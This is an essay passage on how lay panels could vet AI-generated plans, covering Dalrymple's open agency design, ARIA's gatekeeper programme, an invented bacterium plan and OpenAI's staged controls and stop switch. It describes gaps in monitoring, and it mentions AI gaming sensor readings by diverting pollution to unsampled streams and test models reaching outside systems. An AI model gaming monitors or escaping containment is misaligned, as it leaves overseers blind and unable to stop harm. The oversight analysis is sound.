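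David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, gave people more to do in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). AI services help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world. Other services help "stakeholders" state what they want, partly by showing them outcomes that match their stated wishes but they would probably hate. A planner then searches for a plan, and a checking program must show that, according to the model, the plan very probably stays within agreed safety limits. The stakeholders receive reports on the plan and on what would happen without it, then vote on whether to go ahead. The plan would run for a limited time, perhaps some decades, to avoid locking people in.

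Dalrymple would prefer the voters to agree on firm limits, as they do when they make laws. He does not expect them to judge the plan's inner workings. He calls people's informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and is even more doubtful that people could evaluate plans.

A mathematical proof helps more with uncertainty than with ignorance. Dalrymple would require the plan to be safe across a wide range of models, which helps if nobody knows the right probabilities. But the proof would not cover a harm missing from all the models, as ozone damage from CFCs would have been in 1960.

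ARIA, a British government research agency, took up Dalrymple's ideas in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would let through only outputs with a proof of safety. AI then improved faster than ARIA had expected. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work, because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, thinks international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). The programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on tools that help AI agents prove that software and control systems work correctly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

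The public still has a role in the programme. Ammann wants ways for varied groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, and ARIA has funded six teams to study how the technical work can reflect society's values. In this version people would help set the limits a plan has to meet, whereas Dalrymple's original design also let them vote on the plan.

### What a panel would probably decide

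We can predict how citizens would treat such a plan only by inference from panels on other technologies. Those panels suggest that lay reviewers would tend to accept a plan in stages, with monitoring, a way to reverse it and a named body responsible for stopping it. They would be more likely to refuse if they trusted nobody to enforce the conditions, especially if they had an acceptable alternative.

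The panels on AI cast doubt on this prediction, because they rarely asked for trials or ways to undo a decision. But they mostly discussed products that people already used and that a company could switch off. A plan that nobody has started, and that would change something physical, is more like a nuclear waste repository. The British juries of 2019 accepted unexplained AI in medicine when they knew how accurate it was. A plan that people will carry out only once has no record of accuracy, which gives reviewers another reason to ask for a trial.

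### An invented plan

Suppose an AI system has designed a soil bacterium that takes nitrogen from the air and feeds it to wheat, so farmers need 80% less fertiliser. The AI's 60,000-page plan covers a whole country for 15 years. Machines run by the AI would spread the bacterium, read sensors in the fields and adjust the strain every week. Biologists can confirm many of the steps, but no biologist can explain why the plan as a whole should work.

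A lay panel might approve the plan on these conditions:

- Farmers on one island try the bacterium first, then those in one county, then the whole country, with a new decision before each step.
- A university records the state of the soil, rivers and insects for two years before the first release, and continues measuring afterwards.
- The bacterium depends on a nutrient that farmers supply, so that it dies out when they stop. Researchers prove this on the island before anyone releases it in the county.
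- The environment agency can stop the project at any time, and the developer pays into a clean-up fund in advance.

These conditions are sensible, and they cover the three probabilities that determine whether a pilot prevents a disaster: *s*, that the pilot itself causes the full harm; *d*, that monitors detect the harm in time; and *r*, that stopping works. If *s* is 0.05, *d* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9, the conditions have a 68% chance of preventing the loss (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). With the gains and losses from the earlier worked example, which had a 20% chance of losing 300, the pilot is worth about 51, compared with 20 for immediate release.

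### How a capable planner changes the odds

The university has to decide what to measure, and the AI that wrote the plan is an obvious source of suggestions. Suppose the AI has identified 95 of the 100 ways the bacterium could do damage, designed the plan to avoid them, and recommended a sensor for each. The monitoring looks 95% complete. But because the plan avoids those 95, any harm that does occur will probably be one of the other five, which no sensor is designed to detect. The chance of detecting the harm that happens could be close to zero, even though the AI was careful and honest.

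Human experts leave the same kind of gap, but outsiders can often spot what the experts have missed. This is harder when the planner knows far more than the outsiders do. It is still sometimes possible, because local people may know things that are in no database, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did about their peat.

The gap gets worse if the developers reward the AI for good readings. The system might then find ways to improve the readings without improving the rivers, such as sending polluted run-off into streams that nobody samples. The university should therefore choose at least some of its measurements itself and keep them secret from the planner.

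The speed at which the AI changes the strain affects the chance of stopping the project. If the AI adjusts the strain every week and the agency reviews the project every three months, about 13 versions will reach the fields between reviews. An earlier version died out without its nutrient in the island test, but the current one may not. The panel could forbid changes between stages, but then farmers would have to wait for improvements, including fixes for faults.

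Nobody on the panel can read 60,000 pages, so the panel will also need AI systems to check the plan, and the planner may propose which ones. Suppose each of three checkers misses one serious flaw in five. All three will miss only one flaw in 125 if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in five if they all miss the same flaws. Drexler asks for diverse, independent critics, but companies train many of the leading models on similar text, so choosing models from three companies may not be enough. The panel could ask an outside team to plant known errors in practice plans and see which checkers find them.

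The trial may also fail to contain what it is testing. Bacteria could leave the island on a visitor's boots, and the AI running the machines could affect computers elsewhere. In 2026, models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI reached other organisations' real systems, as Anthropic reported in September and OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

The table adds these problems one at a time. All the figures are invented.

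| Situation | s | d | r | Chance of preventing the loss | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions work as intended | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 68% | 51 |
| Monitors measure only what the planner suggested | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 26% | 25 |
| The strain also changes faster than people can review it | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14% | 19 |
| The trial is also poorly sealed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 11% | 16 |

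In the last two rows, the pilot is slightly worse than immediate release because its drawbacks outweigh the little protection it gives society. The panel's conditions are the same in every row, so the panel could not tell from its own report which row applied.

A moratorium might not be better, because it helps only if researchers can find the harm without using the bacterium. They may not be able to do that if they don't understand the plan. If they had a 30% chance of finding the harm, the moratorium in the earlier example would be worth only 8.

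The size of the worst outcome matters even more. If the possible loss is 3,000 instead of 300, the pilot is worth about −120 even when the conditions work as intended, and refusal is better. If nobody fully understands the plan, it may be impossible to estimate the worst loss, and the panel would do better to limit the loss directly. For example, it could forbid any version of the bacterium that can survive a winter, or keep the project out of the country's main wheat region until farmers elsewhere have used the bacterium for ten years.

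### How people approve AI plans now

The direct evidence on people approving AI plans concerns much smaller decisions. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how involved participants could be in the planning and the execution. The agents could work well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary, but people easily trusted plausible plans that were wrong.

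A person could have checked those plans in a few minutes, but reviewers could not check the wheat plan in a lifetime, so they would have even more reason to judge it by how convincing it sounded. But a panel has days to question witnesses, and somebody could pay them to look for errors.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each action and instead watching for trouble. In a separate 2026 article, the company reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission.

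Most of the requests may have been harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may not look closely at the next one. Programmers can also undo most mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their files, so they have less need to be careful.

These figures are mainly evidence against requiring a person to approve every action, a condition that participants in Stanford's poll on AI agents favoured for risky tasks. They are less relevant to a panel that decides three times in 15 years whether a project may expand. A few decisions, each based on a lot of evidence, would probably protect the wheat panel better than having a citizen approve every weekly change.

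### Stages and a stop mechanism at OpenAI

OpenAI already applies some of the conditions the panels favour to its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave as intended. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's own code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour.

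OpenAI has also built a central stop mechanism for its research computers. According to the company's *Control Room*, the mechanism halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and also halts it if the mechanism itself fails. GM maize in the EU had the opposite default, since farmers could keep growing it while governments failed to decide.

Even with a fast switch, somebody has to decide to use it. On 20 September 2026 a model in training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. An agent that acted once a second could take 9,000 actions in that time. OpenAI now has its system stop a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop works for a danger that people can define in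 advance, but a person will still have to judge an unfamiliar problem before the work is stopped.

The best evidence for introducing AI in stages comes from an earlier case at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that nobody had foreseen and the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. But these failures showed up quickly, in software that the company controlled. Damage from a soil bacterium might take ten years to appear, and nobody could switch the bacterium off.

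Other conditions at OpenAI are harder to check. In August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes its statement that it would first use smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models do what people intend. This moratorium would end when the company knew enough, and outsiders had no way to tell when that was. The following month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run of their most advanced models. It said it was still working towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power.

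Panels have usually wanted someone independent to enforce their conditions. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group can examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Outside assessors make it more likely that someone will notice a problem, but they make a halt more likely only if they can order one or if ignoring them would embarrass the company. The South Australian jurors, who did not trust their own government to enforce conditions, would probably have wanted stronger enforcement than this.

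### Could AI make the conditions stronger?

AI could also help reviewers. Monitoring has often been weak because it takes a lot of skilled work, and AI systems could analyse satellite images, river samples and medical records far more cheaply than people can. Ammann wants tools that compare new observations with the mathematical model of a system and flag mismatches. Such tools could improve the search for unforeseen harms because the model's predictions provide a baseline, so nobody has to name a harm first.

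More measurements also produce more false alarms, but that is manageable if AI systems can investigate them cheaply. AI systems can't detect a change in something no instrument records, so somebody would have to pay for wide-ranging, long-running measurements.

AI planners could also make projects easier to undo. Most panels have had to judge a single technology, but an open agency could produce dozens of plans. The wheat panel could ask for the best plan that farmers could reverse within a year, then compare its fertiliser savings with those of the original plan. If it saved 60% instead of 80%, many members might prefer it. They might also find it easier to refuse the riskier plan, because they would no longer be giving up most of the benefit.

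The programme Ammann describes includes control systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that can take over. If the backup is simple, people could understand it even if they can't understand the main controller. This design suits a power grid, where engineers know what a safe state looks like, better than a field of living bacteria.

The panel would also need evidence, beyond the planner's assurance, that a plan is reversible. The simplest test is to try reversing it. Researchers could remove the bacterium from half the farms on the island and check whether the soil returned to its earlier state. Reviewers can judge the result without understanding how the plan works, although reversing it on an island after two years does not guarantee that it could be reversed across a whole country after ten.

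### Setting limits in advance

Perhaps citizens should not judge individual plans. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies should decide beforehand what society values and how much risk it will accept, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose technical failures. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had helped to set.

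This division of work deals with the problem of speed. If AI systems produced 1,000 plans a year and a panel spent four days on each, panels would need 4,000 days of meetings. One set of limits could instead apply to all the plans, and computers could enforce some of those limits instantly. Citizens can also understand a limit such as "no release that we cannot reverse within a year" without understanding the plan that must meet it.

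People tend to set limits on harms they already know about. To guard against unforeseen harms, it is more useful to limit general properties, such as how far something can spread, how long it lasts and how many people depend on it.

Someone also has to turn each limit into something measurable. "Reverse" could mean that the bacterium is gone, or that the soil is as fertile as before. The choice may decide which plans pass, much as the EU's 0.9% threshold decides which foods need a GM label. If an AI system chooses the measure, the panel is again relying on a system it can't fully check. Dalrymple's idea of showing people unwelcome outcomes that satisfy their own wording would help. Members who saw a field with no bacteria and no earthworms would know to rewrite the rule.

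A review afterwards can lead to better rules for the next plan, and officials who expect one may be more careful. But it can't reverse permanent damage, so citizens would still need a say before the few steps that are hardest to undo. In the invented case, they could let limits set in advance govern the weekly adjustments on the island, and meet again before the bacterium reached the mainland.
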